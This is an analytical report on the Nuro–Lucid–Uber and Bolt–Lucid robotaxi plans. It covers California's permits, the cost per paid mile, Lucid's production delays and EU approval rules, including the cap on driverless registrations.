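Two California agencies have to approve a robotaxi service. The DMV decides whether the vehicle may drive itself on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Nuro applies to both because the state treats the developer of the driving system as the manufacturer.

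| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Nuro's position for the Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | DMV | Tests with nobody at the wheel | Held since April 2026 |
| Drivered pilot | CPUC | Free rides with a safety driver | Held since 7 May 2026 |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Free rides with no driver | Not held in May 2026 |
| Deployment | DMV | Operation beyond testing | Approval for the Gravity needed |
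| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Paid rides with no driver | Needed |

Nuro already had the DMV's permission to test its small delivery vehicles without a driver, and the first permit extends that permission to the Gravity, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*. Nuro dates the approval to April, while Faisal gives May, when Nuro publicised it. The cars may drive day or night at up to 45 mph, which is too slow for most freeways. They may operate in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, including in light rain and fog, according to InsideEVs' *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Get California Permit That Tesla Hasn't Even Applied For*. San Francisco is a separate county, so Nuro would need a wider permit to test there without a driver.

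The California Public Utilities Commission's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026) is narrower still. It forbids any payment, requires a licensed test driver in the car and excludes airports unless the airport agrees. It runs until May 2029. The commission also let Nuro use manufacturer's plates for up to a year instead of registering the cars commercially. That exemption suits a pilot, but a full service needs commercial registration, as Commissioner Baker points out in a proposed ruling, *Track 1A Decision* (2026).

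Before Nuro can charge fares, it needs the DMV's approval to deploy the Gravity. Nuro received California's first deployment permit in 2020, but Smart Cities Dive (2020) reported that it was for a paid delivery service using converted Toyota Priuses and Nuro's own R2 vehicles. The Assembly's briefing now names Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit, so Nuro's may have lapsed. Even if it is still valid, changing it could bring new mileage and safety-case requirements, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's technology blog.

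The California DMV's new rules require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. The company must cover those miles across the area and conditions in which it wants to operate, so testing only in Mountain View would not qualify it to serve San Francisco. Fifty cars each driving 50 miles a day would finish the driverless part in 20 days. That distance is weak evidence of safety, since 50,000 miles without a particular kind of crash shows only that such a crash probably happens less than once in about 17,000 miles.

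With the DMV's permit, Nuro can seek the CPUC's, for which it must submit a formal request called a Tier 3 advice letter. The CPUC's staff review the request and draft a resolution, and the commissioners vote on it.

The first permit to charge fares may come with tight limits. When the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved paid driverless rides by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, it allowed 30 cars on certain San Francisco streets, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph and in good weather (*CPUC Issues First Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Deployment Permit*). Cruise later lost its DMV permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the company allegedly withheld part of the video.

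Nuro's remote staff will also have to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. If officials declare an emergency zone, Nuro must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. The DMV can now respond to problems by cutting the number of cars, their hours or their area. Previously, its only formal power was to suspend or revoke the permit.

### The move from 2026 to 2027

In their July 2025 announcement, which O'Melveny reproduces, the companies promised a first launch in a major American city "next year". They named the Bay Area that October and repeated the 2026 date at CES in January. In June they were still aiming for the end of 2026, but on 24 November they moved the public launch to the first quarter of 2027. Neither GeekRadar nor Faisal reports a reason for the delay.

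Nuro had its driverless testing permit in April but did not announce driverless tests on public roads until seven months later, so a lack of permission probably did not cause the delay. The hardware and software upgrade may account for some of that time, or Nuro may have needed longer to be confident that the car was ready. By late November a 2026 launch was no longer realistic, since five weeks would hardly have been enough to drive the required miles and get both approvals.

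The new date is also tight. Baker's proposed ruling went out on 4 September and could not come to a vote before 8 October, nearly five weeks later. If a resolution on Nuro took as long, the CPUC's staff would have to publish it by late February for paid rides to begin by the end of March, and the DMV would have to approve the Gravity before that. None of the November reports mentions a deployment permit. The companies can meet their date if both agencies approve at the first attempt, but a request for more evidence could delay the launch until the second quarter.

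Employees will take the first rides without a driver. Houston is due to follow the Bay Area in mid-2027, and California's permits will not be valid there.

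## The Midsize platform and the cost of a robotaxi mile

The Uber and Bolt minimums total 60,000 vehicles, and 50,000 of them are from the Midsize family, which Lucid does not yet sell. Both companies are willing to wait for it because a fleet owner has to earn back the price of every car from fares. Part of the Gravity's $81,750 starting price covers acceleration and finish that private luxury buyers want, but a passenger on a ten-minute ride is unlikely to pay much extra for either.

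### A smaller battery and fewer parts

Lucid's Midsize platform is a common underbody, battery, motor and set of electronics from which the company can develop several models. At its investor day in March 2026, Lucid named two of them, the Cosmos and the Earth, both SUVs, and promised details of a third later. All three should start under $50,000, according to Electrek's *Lucid takes aim at the Tesla Cybercab with Lunar*.

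Lucid cuts costs mainly by fitting a smaller battery. It estimates that the battery makes up roughly 30 to 40 percent of an electric car's cost, so a car that travels further on each kilowatt-hour can be cheaper to build. Potter reports in *Lucid's Sub-$50,000 Electric SUV Is Coming Into Focus In New Teaser* that Lucid projects the Cosmos will have a 69-kilowatt-hour battery, a range of about 300 miles and an efficiency of up to 4.5 miles per kilowatt-hour.

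A car that got only 3.5 miles per kilowatt-hour would need a battery of about 86 kilowatt-hours to go as far as the Cosmos, whose battery is a fifth smaller. If battery cost is proportional to size, the smaller battery saves 6 to 8 percent of the cost of the car. That helps, but most of the drop from the Gravity's price must come from elsewhere, presumably from a smaller car with simpler parts.

Lucid's examples of simpler parts include Atlas, a new electric drive unit that is smaller and lighter than the company's current one. Its housings and mounts are identical at the front and rear of the car, so the factory can make one design in larger numbers. Lucid has also left out the usual mouldings along the tops of the doors, which saves the cost of the parts and the time to fit them.

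The efficiency would also shorten charging times for a fleet owner. Lucid estimates that the Cosmos can add 200 miles of range in 14 minutes. At the 100 kilowatts available to each car in a full Houston depot, adding that range would take about 28 minutes, compared with about 34 for a car that gets 3.5 miles per kilowatt-hour.

A small battery also has a drawback for a taxi, because it goes through more charging cycles to cover the same distance. Over 300,000 miles, a battery with a 300-mile range goes through the equivalent of 1,000 full charges and loses some capacity.

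All these figures are Lucid's own projections. Potter notes that the Cosmos has no range certified by the US Environmental Protection Agency and no prices for individual versions. A robotaxi version would use more energy than the private car, since its computers draw power and its roof sensors add drag.

### Lunar has no production date

At the same event, Lucid showed the Lunar, a two-seat robotaxi concept that uses the Midsize platform and has no steering wheel or pedals. Winterhoff sat in it with Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald. The news site GDN Online reported that Lucid projected about 5.5 miles per kilowatt-hour for the Lunar.

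Lucid has not scheduled the Lunar for production. Its announcement called the car "still in the concept phase", and Edmunds' *Lucid Could Build a Robotaxi. Here's What It Would Look Like* reported that the company had no immediate plans to build it. Lucid told TechCrunch that it was not yet actively working on the car, according to heise online's *Lucid Motors announces robotaxi and new mid-size vehicles*. Patrick, in *Lucid Lunar Is A Robotaxi Concept Built With Uber*, thought the car could launch before the end of the decade, but Lucid's statement to TechCrunch is better evidence of the company's plans.

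The Lunar does not appear to be part of Uber's order either, since Lucid described the Midsize vehicles in that order as SUVs. Tesla is much further along with its robotaxi, the Cybercab. It built the first one in February 2026 and expected to start mass production in April, according to Reuters' *Lucid unveils steering wheel-free robotaxi concept, taking aim at Tesla’s Cybercab* (2026).

A two-seater would suit a fleet that already has larger cars for families and groups, but depot staff could not drive it manually the way they can drive the Gravity.

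### Hyperion and the plan for private Level 4 cars

Hyperion, the Nvidia hardware in the Bolt plan, saves carmakers from developing their own set of computers and sensors. Its common set of sensors also lets developers of driving software reuse more of their work from one car model to the next. The software learns from camera, radar and lidar data, so moving a camera or changing a sensor can mean collecting new data and repeating tests.

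The driving software for Hyperion is supplied separately. The carmaker still has to provide the backup systems and the controllers that carry out the software's commands. Someone also has to adapt the software to local roads and gather the evidence that regulators require.

Lucid has its own agreement with Nvidia for cars sold to private buyers. On 28 October 2025, Lucid (2025) announced that it planned to sell one of the first privately owned Level 4 vehicles. It intends to fit its Midsize cars with two Nvidia Drive AGX Thor computers, along with cameras, radar and lidar. The computers would run DriveOS, Nvidia's operating system for vehicles, and the cars would rely on a separate Nvidia product, Drive AV, to drive themselves.

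Lucid plans to start with a system for the Gravity and Midsize that can follow a whole route while a person watches the road. The company calls this "L2++", but it is still Level 2. Level 4 would come later, in the Midsize cars, but Lucid did not give a date.

Lucid plans to charge private owners $69 to $199 a month for driver assistance and self-driving features, Carscoops reported. At the top price, it would collect $2,388 a year from each subscriber. These subscriptions are separate from both robotaxi programmes, whose fares go to other companies.

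A private Level 4 car also poses different problems from a robotaxi. A robotaxi stays within an area its operator has tested, and depot staff can clean its sensors every day. A private owner may neglect the sensors and will want to drive to many more places, but can take the wheel wherever the system does not work. Success with one would therefore be only partial evidence that Lucid and its partners could manage the other.

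The two kinds of car could still share hardware. If many private buyers chose the Level 4 equipment, Lucid would order more computers and sensors, probably at lower prices, and would need fewer changes to turn the car into a robotaxi. But a car that starts under $50,000 is unlikely to include all the equipment as standard, so the saving depends on how many buyers pay extra for it.

### What a paid mile costs

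A robotaxi drives many miles without a passenger, to reach the next pick-up, a charger or a depot. The fares from the paid miles have to cover those empty miles too. The cost of each paid mile is therefore:

**[(purchase price − resale value) ÷ lifetime miles + energy + servicing + insurance + remote support] ÷ share of miles with a passenger**

The purchase price includes the driving system. Costs from energy to remote support are counted per mile driven. If a mile costs 60 cents to drive and the car carries a passenger on half its miles, each paid mile costs $1.20.

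The costs of Uber's Lucid fleet are not public, because Lucid redacted the Gravity's contract price and no Midsize fleet exists yet. The example below uses Lucid's retail prices and its projections for the Cosmos. All other figures are round, plausible assumptions, kept the same for both cars where possible.

| Input | Gravity | Midsize | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | $81,750 | $50,000 | Lucid's starting price for the Gravity; the top of its target for Midsize |
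| Driving system | $40,000 | $40,000 | Assumption |
| Resale value | $8,175 | $5,000 | Assumption: 10 percent of the car's price and nothing for the driving system |
| Lifetime miles | 300,000 | 300,000 | Assumption: six years at 50,000 miles a year |
| Miles per kilowatt-hour | 3.5 | 4.35 | Assumption for the Gravity; Lucid's projected range divided by battery size for Midsize |
| Electricity | 20 cents per kilowatt-hour | 20 cents per kilowatt-hour | Assumption |
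| Servicing and cleaning | 15 cents a mile | 15 cents a mile | Assumption |
| Insurance | 10 cents a mile | 10 cents a mile | Assumption |
| Remote support | 10 cents a mile | 10 cents a mile | Assumption: one worker costing $40 an hour for every 20 cars, which average 20 mph |
| Share of miles with a passenger | 60 percent | 60 percent | Assumption |

With these inputs, a paid mile costs $1.31 in a Gravity and $1.13 in a Midsize car.

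| Cost | Gravity | Midsize |
|---|---|---|
| Car, less resale value | 24.5 cents | 15.0 cents |
| Driving system | 13.3 cents | 13.3 cents |
| Energy | 5.7 cents | 4.6 cents |
| Servicing, insurance and remote support | 35.0 cents | 35.0 cents |
| Total per mile driven, before rounding | 78.6 cents | 67.9 cents |
| **Total per paid mile** | **$1.31** | **$1.13** |

The Midsize car costs 39 percent less to buy, but a paid mile costs only 14 percent less because the other costs hardly change. About 16 of the 18 cents saved per paid mile come from the lower purchase price and 2 from lower electricity use. Lucid's efficiency therefore helps the fleet owner mainly if the smaller battery makes the car cheaper.

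Even so, the saving is large across a fleet. If 25,000 Midsize cars each drove 300,000 miles, their owners would spend about $800 million less than on the same number of Gravitys. Uber has invested $500 million in Lucid, and its willingness to back the cheaper car makes sense given this saving, although outside fleet operators may receive part of it.

### Utilisation and the driving system

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

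| Assumption | Gravity, per paid mile | Midsize, per paid mile | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.31 | $1.13 | $0.18 |
| Passengers on 50 percent of miles | $1.57 | $1.36 | $0.21 |
| Passengers on 70 percent of miles | $1.12 | $0.97 | $0.15 |
| Driving system at $20,000 | $1.20 | $1.02 | $0.18 |
| Driving system at $80,000 | $1.53 | $1.35 | $0.18 |
| Lifetime of 150,000 miles | $1.94 | $1.60 | $0.34 |

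Finding more passengers can save as much as buying a cheaper car. A Gravity with passengers on 69 percent of its miles would cost the same per paid mile as a Midsize car at 60 percent. Lucid has no influence over the share of miles with passengers, which depends on how many people use the app in a city and how well Uber or Bolt matches them with nearby cars. A large ride-hailing company has an advantage because the next passenger is more likely to be close by.

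The driving system matters about as much as the car. Every extra $10,000 on the system's price adds 5.6 cents to the cost of a paid mile, so a Midsize system that cost $32,000 more than the Gravity's would erase the entire saving. A per-mile fee from Nuro, which the formula does not include, could also reduce the saving.

Lifetime mileage has the largest effect in the table. A fleet owner might get only 150,000 miles from each car because it wore out early, or because it sat parked half the day and became outdated first. Either way, the purchase price is spread over fewer miles, so a cheaper car saves more per mile. An owner who is unsure of demand in a new city therefore has a particularly good reason to prefer Midsize.

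Interest would widen the gap further. At 8 percent a year on the average value of the vehicle and driving system over six years, it would add about 17 cents to a paid mile in the Gravity and 13 cents in the Midsize car. The example also leaves out taxes and the cost of running the app.

The Gravity's starting price may be lower than what a fleet owner would pay. Lucid (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $405 million and 3,953 deliveries, or about $102,000 per vehicle. That figure is rough because it mixes Airs with Gravitys and may include revenue from other sources. If a fleet owner did pay $102,000 for a Gravity, the Midsize saving would grow to about 28 cents. But private buyers often choose more expensive versions than the base model, and a Midsize robotaxi could also cost more than its advertised starting price.

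The Gravity, however, can earn more on some trips. Its robotaxi cabin seats up to six, so Uber could charge a higher fare for a group that would otherwise need two cars. The formula compares only costs, so a fleet may still do best with a mix of Gravity and Midsize vehicles.

### Lucid's own cost claims

Lucid told investors in March that Midsize would have "up to 70% lower unit costs", according to Quartr's *Lucid Group (LCID) Investor Day 2026 summary* (2026). Unit cost here is what Lucid spends to make each vehicle. The comparison is presumably with its current models, and "up to" means the typical reduction could be smaller. If Lucid cut its costs by 70 percent while the price fell by 39 percent, it would keep a good part of the benefit as profit. A fleet owner gains only from a lower price, so Uber's savings depend as much on its bargaining as on Lucid's engineering.

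Lucid claimed a 40 percent lower operating cost for the Lunar, which TeslaMagz's *Lucid unveils Lunar robotaxi in direct challenge to Tesla* describes as a comparison with current robotaxis on the market. Nobody outside Lucid can check the claim without knowing which robotaxis those are and whether operating cost includes the purchase price.

In the worked example, the Gravity costs 40.7 cents a mile to run, excluding the purchase price, so a 40 percent cut would save 16.3 cents. The Lunar's better efficiency would save only 2.1 cents. The remaining 14 cents or so would have to come from servicing, insurance and remote support, where the Lunar's two-seat design without pedals offers no obvious saving of that size.

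If the claim does include the purchase price, the Lunar would have to cost no more than 47.1 cents a mile in total. With the same servicing, insurance and support costs as before, the owner could spend about $25,500 on the car and its driving system together, net of resale value, which is less than the $40,000 assumed for the driving system alone. Lucid might achieve its figure if the comparison is with an older, more expensive robotaxi, but the figure is too vague for a fleet owner to use in a budget.

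### From late 2026 to the second half of 2027

Electrek reported that Lucid was still on track in November 2025 to start Midsize production in late 2026. Lucid repeated that timing at its March 2026 investor day. According to WardsAuto, the public was due to see the finished Cosmos in the summer of 2026, and the car was due to launch before the end of the year.

On 4 August 2026 Silvio Napoli, who had been chief executive for two months, told investors that the Cosmos would not launch until 2027. He gave quality as the main reason. *We launched products before they were ready*, published by The Next Web, quotes his list of Lucid's failures, which included missed commitments and slow responses to quality problems. Owners of the Air and Gravity had complained of faulty key fobs and infotainment systems. For the Cosmos, Lucid has added "quality gates", checks that a car must pass before it leaves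 the company.

Levin reported Napoli's other reasons in *Lucid Delays Cosmos EV To 2027 As Part Of Turnaround Plan*. The factory in Saudi Arabia was not finished, and Lucid was still testing prototypes and building up its supply chain. Lucid reported in its results that day that workers were installing the equipment for stamping, body assembly, painting and final assembly, and had not yet begun production trials. It also reported that it was putting prototypes through durability tests, crash certification and cold-weather driving in New Zealand.

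Napoli's concern about quality is credible, given the complaints about earlier models. But the state of the factory suggests that Lucid could hardly have met the old date even if the car had no quality problems. Lucid therefore delayed at least partly because it had not finished the necessary work, as well as to be more careful.

The new date was unclear at first. Levin reported that production would begin in early 2027 and increase in the second half, while Napoli told CNBC that the Cosmos would come "most likely the second half of '27", according to Electrek. On 9 November he told investors that production itself was due in the second half. Lucid may have delayed production by a few more months between August and November, or some of the August reports may have confused the opening of the factory with the start of production. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lucid Group Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Lucid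 expects to open the Saudi plant in early 2027.

According to Potter, pilot production, in which a carmaker builds a small number of cars to test its methods, had entered its last phase by November. Lucid has promised that in the first quarter of 2027 it will announce dates for production and launch. Until then, the schedule is no more specific than the second half of 2027.

The delay also affects the robotaxi version, which Lucid aims to start building in late 2028. When Uber signed the Midsize agreement in April 2026, the ordinary car was due about two years before the robotaxi. The gap is now 12 to 18 months, so Lucid will have less time to find and fix faults in private customers' cars before it builds vehicles that have to work all day without a driver.

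## The Bolt plan for Europe and the approval rules it must pass

Bolt, based in Tallinn, Estonia, announced its plan with Lucid on 17 September 2026, six weeks after Lucid had postponed the Cosmos. All of the plan's 25,000 or more vehicles would come from the Midsize family, so Bolt depends on the delayed car even more than Uber does. European Union (EU) rules also currently allow companies to register only 1,500 driverless cars of any one type each year, a limit Uber does not face at home.

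### What Bolt and Lucid announced

Lucid and Bolt plan to develop an autonomy-ready Midsize vehicle together from the product stage (Lambert, 2026, *Lucid and Bolt to deploy 25,000 autonomous EVs across Europe*). This means designing the car for a Level 4 driving system instead of adapting it later. Uber, by contrast, began with a Gravity that Lucid had already designed. Bolt can probably still influence the robotaxi version of Midsize, but not much of the underlying car, because Lucid had reached the last phase of pilot production by November.

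A dedicated unit, Bolt Autonomous Driving Solutions, will run the programme. It will set the requirements for the car, build the depots and operating systems, and negotiate with cities. Lucid will work through Lucid Technologies, a new division that combines its AI, driver assistance and autonomy teams.

Markus Villig, Bolt's founder and chief executive, said that data, software, vehicles and operations must "work as one system built for European roads and regulation". When he said this, the companies had not chosen the software.

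### What the announcement left out

Lucid (2026) wrote in the companies' release that Bolt "aims to deploy" at least 25,000 vehicles. Holloway (2026), in *Lucid shares jump on Bolt robotaxi deal, but gaps remain*, pointed out that the pact carried no firm order. Browning therefore overstated the commitment by writing that Bolt had "agreed to deploy" the cars. The companies also did not announce a payment from Bolt, a first delivery date or a supplier of driving software. The only deadline they gave, 2035, is for a larger Bolt target.

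The word "aims" does not by itself show whether a contract exists, since Uber also used it in July 2025, when it already had a contract with Lucid. But neither Lucid nor Bolt has announced a comparable contract for the European cars. S&P Global's *Lucid expands robo-taxi partnership with Uber* rightly calls Uber's 35,000 vehicles a purchase commitment, whereas Bolt has only stated a plan to put vehicles into service.

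| | Uber | Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Two signed contracts with conditional minimums, 35,000 vehicles in total | Deployment plan for at least 25,000 vehicles, no order |
| Money paid | $500 million for Lucid shares | None announced |
| Vehicle | 10,000 Gravitys and 25,000 Midsize vehicles | Midsize, exact model not named |
| Driving system | Nuro's, now in tests without a safety driver | Nvidia's, not yet adapted to European roads |
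| Owner of the cars | Uber or its designated fleet operators | Bolt, by its stated intention |
| Dates | Paid rides in the first quarter of 2027; Midsize robotaxi production from late 2028 | Data collection in Madrid in 2027; no date for deliveries or rides |

Bolt has good reasons not to order yet. Lucid has not started producing the car, nobody has approved it for driverless use in Europe, and Bolt cannot know what it will cost to run. But the plan offers Lucid little protection. If Bolt lost interest, Lucid would have no minimum order to enforce and no investment from Bolt to cover the engineering it had done.

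### Madrid in 2027

Bolt filled one of the gaps on 21 October, when it chose Nvidia's Alpamayo Stack, which Lambert describes as a mix of "reasoning AI" and classical perception and planning. In classical software, separate programs identify the objects around the car and calculate a path using rules that engineers can inspect. A reasoning model works through a situation before choosing a manoeuvre, which may help with events engineers did not foresee. But it is harder to check, so combining the two makes sense for a company that must convince regulators.

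Nvidia presented more of this technology in Berlin on the same day. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026), a Chinese report on the event, a new model called Alpamayo 2 Edge has two billion parameters and should run ten times a second on the Drive AGX Thor computer, so a car at 50 km/h would travel about 1.4 metres between results. Nvidia also introduced Halos SAFE, a framework that links simulation, hardware tests, road tests and fleet monitoring so that developers can trace each safety claim to its evidence. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland worked on the assessment process. The framework could help Bolt prepare an application, but Bolt must still produce the evidence for its own cars and cities.

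Bolt's first cars in Madrid will not operate as taxis. El Español's *Bolt entra en la guerra del taxi autónomo en Madrid* (2026) announces a new service for 2027 in its headline, while Economía Digital's *Bolt entra en la batalla de los robotaxis en Madrid con Nvidia* (2026) more cautiously reports that the European programme will begin there that year. Lambert adds that Bolt needs regulatory approval even to collect data in Madrid. Germany and France are the next priorities.

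Bolt has not named the Lucid model it will use in Madrid. Midsize production is not due to start until the second half of 2027, so an earlier start in Madrid would require prototypes or another model, perhaps the Gravity. Data from a Gravity would still show how people drive and park in Madrid, but Bolt and Nvidia would have to repeat some of the work for the Midsize car's sensors.

The software will also not be unique to Bolt. Nvidia (2026) announced in March that robotaxis with its complete driving system would appear on Uber's app in 28 markets by 2028, starting with Los Angeles and San Francisco. If some of those markets are in Europe, Bolt could be competing with cars that run much the same software. Its advantage would then have to come from European data, lower costs or better service.

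### Bolt's target of 100,000 vehicles

Bolt wants 100,000 autonomous vehicles on its platform by 2035. It had the same target in December 2025, when it announced a partnership with Stellantis, the group that owns Peugeot, Fiat and Opel. Prawitz noted in *Autonomous Driving Partnership With Bolt* that the companies had not specified whether Stellantis would supply all the vehicles. The Lucid plan would cover a quarter of the target, so Stellantis would not supply them all.

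The agreement with Stellantis is even looser than the one with Lucid. According to Highways News' *Stellantis and Bolt partner to advance large-scale deployment of driverless mobility*, the two companies will "jointly explore" driverless vehicles based on a medium-sized van and on Stellantis's platform for small cars. Prawitz reports that series production should begin in 2029. A van could carry groups and a small car would suit single passengers, so they may complement the Lucids. But Stellantis could also offer Bolt a cheaper car for the same trips, which would weaken Lucid's position in price negotiations with Bolt.

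In June 2026, Bolt and Stellantis started a year-long test in Luxembourg with the Chinese company Pony.ai. The Star's *Bolt tests self-driving taxi in Luxembourg* (2026) reports that it began with five vehicles in the town of Bissen and should grow to 30, with some in Luxembourg City. According to Pony.ai's *Bolt, Pony.ai and Stellantis to launch autonomous mobility testing program in Luxembourg*, the aim is to be ready for driverless operation by the end of the pilot. If the pilot succeeds, Bolt will have a tested alternative to both Lucid's car and Nvidia's software before Lucid is due to build its first Midsize robotaxi.

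Bolt's target of 100,000 robotaxis looks very ambitious next to the consulting firm BCG's forecast. BCG expects only 120,000 in all of Europe by 2035, according to University of Georgia's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis*. Bolt would need 83 percent of them, and the Lucids alone would make up 21 percent. The same article puts Waymo's fleet at around 3,000 cars, so Bolt plans to buy more than eight times as many cars from Lucid as Waymo runs today.

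BCG's forecast could easily be wrong. The article also cites a worldwide forecast for 2035 that ranges from 700,000 to three million robotaxis, which shows how uncertain demand is. Still, Bolt's target requires both a larger European market than BCG expects and a large share of that market, so Lucid would be unwise to treat its quarter of the target as a sales forecast.

### Whether Bolt can pay for the cars

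Drivers normally bring their own cars to a ride-hailing platform. Lambert says Bolt's platform has 4.5 million drivers and couriers. Robotaxis would change Bolt's business considerably, because it intends to buy the cars itself and would keep paying for them when demand was low.

The earlier worked example assumed $50,000 for a Midsize car and $40,000 for its driving system. At those prices, Bolt would spend:

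- $2.25 billion on 25,000 Lucids
- about $320 million a year if it spread those purchases evenly from 2029 to 2035
- $9 billion on 100,000 vehicles, if the others cost the same.

These sums leave out depots, chargers, European taxes and any import duty. In January 2022, Bolt raised €628 million (about $710 million at the time) at a valuation of €7.4 billion. The full amount raised would buy roughly 8,000 of these cars.

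Bolt could therefore probably pay for the first few thousand cars, especially if it bought them in stages. It would need lenders or leasing companies for the rest. They would want evidence that the cars earn enough to repay the loans and that they could resell the cars if Bolt failed. A Lucid with driving software approved only for Bolt's service might fetch little more than an ordinary used Lucid. Borrowing will be much easier once Bolt has run a few hundred profitable robotaxis for a year or two.

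Fares may be a greater problem in some of Bolt's markets. In the example, a paid mile in a Midsize car cost $1.13, or about $3.50 for a five-kilometre trip, before interest, tax and the cost of the app. Robotaxis save the most where drivers are expensive. In cities with low wages, a driver with a cheap car may cost Bolt less than a new Lucid, so Bolt could profitably use fewer robotaxis than its presence in hundreds of cities suggests.

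### How the EU approves a driverless car

In the US, carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards. In the EU, a manufacturer first needs type approval, an official certificate that a vehicle model meets the rules and may be sold and registered. The manufacturer applies to the authority of one member state, such as Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA), and a full EU approval is then valid in all 27 member states. Lucid has been through this process for the cars it already sells in Europe, which need a human driver.

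Regulation 2022/1426 added rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. They cover cars that carry passengers within a predefined area, including "dual-mode" cars, which a person can also drive. A Midsize robotaxi with a steering wheel would be one of these. Officials assess the system in several ways:

1. They examine the manufacturer's safety case and audit how it manages safety inside the company.
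2. They check how the car handles a range of traffic scenarios, such as turning across traffic or reacting to a pedestrian who steps into the road.
3. They have the car tested on a track and on public roads.
4. They judge whether the manufacturer's simulations are realistic enough to count as evidence.
5. They require reports on safety after the car enters service.

The regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average speed of 20 mph, that is one death per 200 million miles, less than half the average rate on American roads. A fleet of 25,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, could still be involved in about 11 deaths a year without exceeding the limit.

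Under an amendment to the approval rules that took effect in March 2026, the manufacturer must ensure that its safety management covers every organisation that develops, builds or operates the driving system, including suppliers and service providers. Lucid, Nvidia and Bolt will share this work but have not announced which of them will apply for approval. The applicant will need contracts that give it access to the other companies' safety records and some control over the changes they make.

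### The cap of 1,500 vehicles a year

Driverless cars can currently get EU approval only through the small-series scheme, which exempts them from some of the ordinary rules in return for a limit on numbers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the March amendment, confirms that the limit is 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year across the EU. It lifts the limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h, but keeps it for robotaxis.

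Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) refers only to large-scale deployment of valet parking, so its title could mislead readers.

At 1,500 a year, Bolt would need 16.7 years to register 25,000 cars of one type. If it registered the first in 2029, shortly after Lucid is due to start building Midsize robotaxis for Uber, it would register the last in 2045. The next table shows how more types would change this.

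| Number of vehicle types | Most that Bolt could register from 2029 to 2035 | Time to reach 25,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,500 | 16.7 years |
| 2 | 21,000 | 8.3 years |
| 3 | 31,500 | 5.6 years |

The cap will hardly matter in the early years. Putting 1,500 Lucids into service in its first year would be a major achievement for Bolt, since Waymo has built up a fleet of only about 3,000. Getting the car approved will be the bigger problem at that stage. The cap will become a serious obstacle when Bolt wants to grow quickly, which is also when Lucid would expect to earn the most from the plan.

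### Ways round the cap

Lucid plans three Midsize models, which might count as more than one type. EU rules distinguish types of car mainly by the manufacturer and the essential structure of the body, so the Cosmos and the Earth might count separately even though they share a platform. If all three models counted as separate types, Bolt could reach 25,000 robotaxis before the end of 2035. But Lucid would have to develop and certify three robotaxis instead of one, losing some of the savings from the shared platform. An approval authority might also decide that two of the models were too alike to count as different types.

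Germany passed its own law on driverless vehicles in 2021. The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) issues a permit for the vehicle, and state authorities then approve the area where it will operate. The law has no annual cap like the EU's, so Bolt may be able to register more cars there, but the permit is valid only in Germany. If Bolt registered 5,000 Lucids under the German system and the remaining 20,000 under a single EU type, registering those 20,000 would still take more than 13 years.

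Under Article 39 of the EU's main type-approval regulation, a national authority can approve new technology that does not fit the existing rules. Until the Commission authorises the approval for the whole Union, it applies only in that country and any others that choose to accept it. The Commission can also limit the number of vehicles, so this exemption might help Bolt start sooner without allowing it to register more cars.

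Highways News reports that Bolt operates in more than 50 countries, 23 of them in the EU. Cars registered in the United Kingdom do not count towards the EU limit, but the UK has its own approval system, which requires a separate application. Lucid would probably also have to build right-hand-drive cars for the UK.

Changing the rules is the most promising solution, because it would remove the cap instead of working around it. The Commission wrote in its March amendment that technical and regulatory progress had made large-scale deployment of fully automated vehicles possible. It said it would lift the limit "starting with" valet parking, which implies that other uses will follow. Bolt can also wait, since it is unlikely to need more than 1,500 Lucids a year before about 2030.

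The European Commission has been slow to allow fully automated vehicles in unlimited numbers. When it adopted Regulation 2022/1426, it intended to have rules for this ready by July 2024. By March 2026, it had lifted the limit only for cars moving slowly through car parks, after writing detailed safety requirements and test scenarios for parking. City streets involve higher speeds and far more kinds of encounter, so the equivalent rules for robotaxis will be harder to write and agree on.

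Bolt's plan is therefore possible under today's rules only if Lucid certifies several vehicle types or Bolt combines different approval routes. The rules could plausibly change before 2030, but Lucid cannot count on that when it decides how many cars to build.

### Permission to run the service

Regulation 2022/1426 leaves member states free to decide where driverless vehicles may operate and how to regulate passenger services. Even after it has an EU certificate for the Lucid, Bolt must therefore get permission to operate the car as a taxi in each country, and often in each region or city.

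In Germany, the operator needs a vehicle permit, an approved operating area and a technical supervisor, a person who can switch the car off remotely or authorise a manoeuvre when it gets stuck. A company that carries paying passengers also needs a licence under passenger transport law. Fortune (2025) quoted an industry view that expansion is easier in the United States because regulations differ between European countries and even between regions within Germany. American states have different rules too, but a company approved in California or Texas gains access to a very large market under one set of state rules, while Bolt would need approval in several countries to reach as many people.

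Madrid may be a good place for Bolt to begin, since a clear procedure would help it plan. Lambert reported that Jevgeni Kabanov, Bolt's president and head of autonomous driving, praised the region for "pioneering a structured framework for commercial autonomous mobility", though Kabanov has an obvious interest in praising the officials whose approval he needs. Two days before the Lucid announcement, Browning reported that Uber and WeRide, another Chinese developer, had secured Spain's first national Level 4 permit.

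### Competitors already on European roads

The most advanced service is in Zagreb, Croatia. EVwire reported that Verne, a local company, had opened a public robotaxi service there with nine cars, offering the first paid rides in Europe. In August 2026, according to Browning, Zagreb became the first European city to offer the public fully driverless rides, so the earlier rides presumably had a safety operator on board. Verne uses Pony.ai's driving system. Claims Journal's *Lucid, Bolt Team up to Deploy 25,000 Robotaxis Across Europe* (2026) names Uber as the third partner in the August launch.

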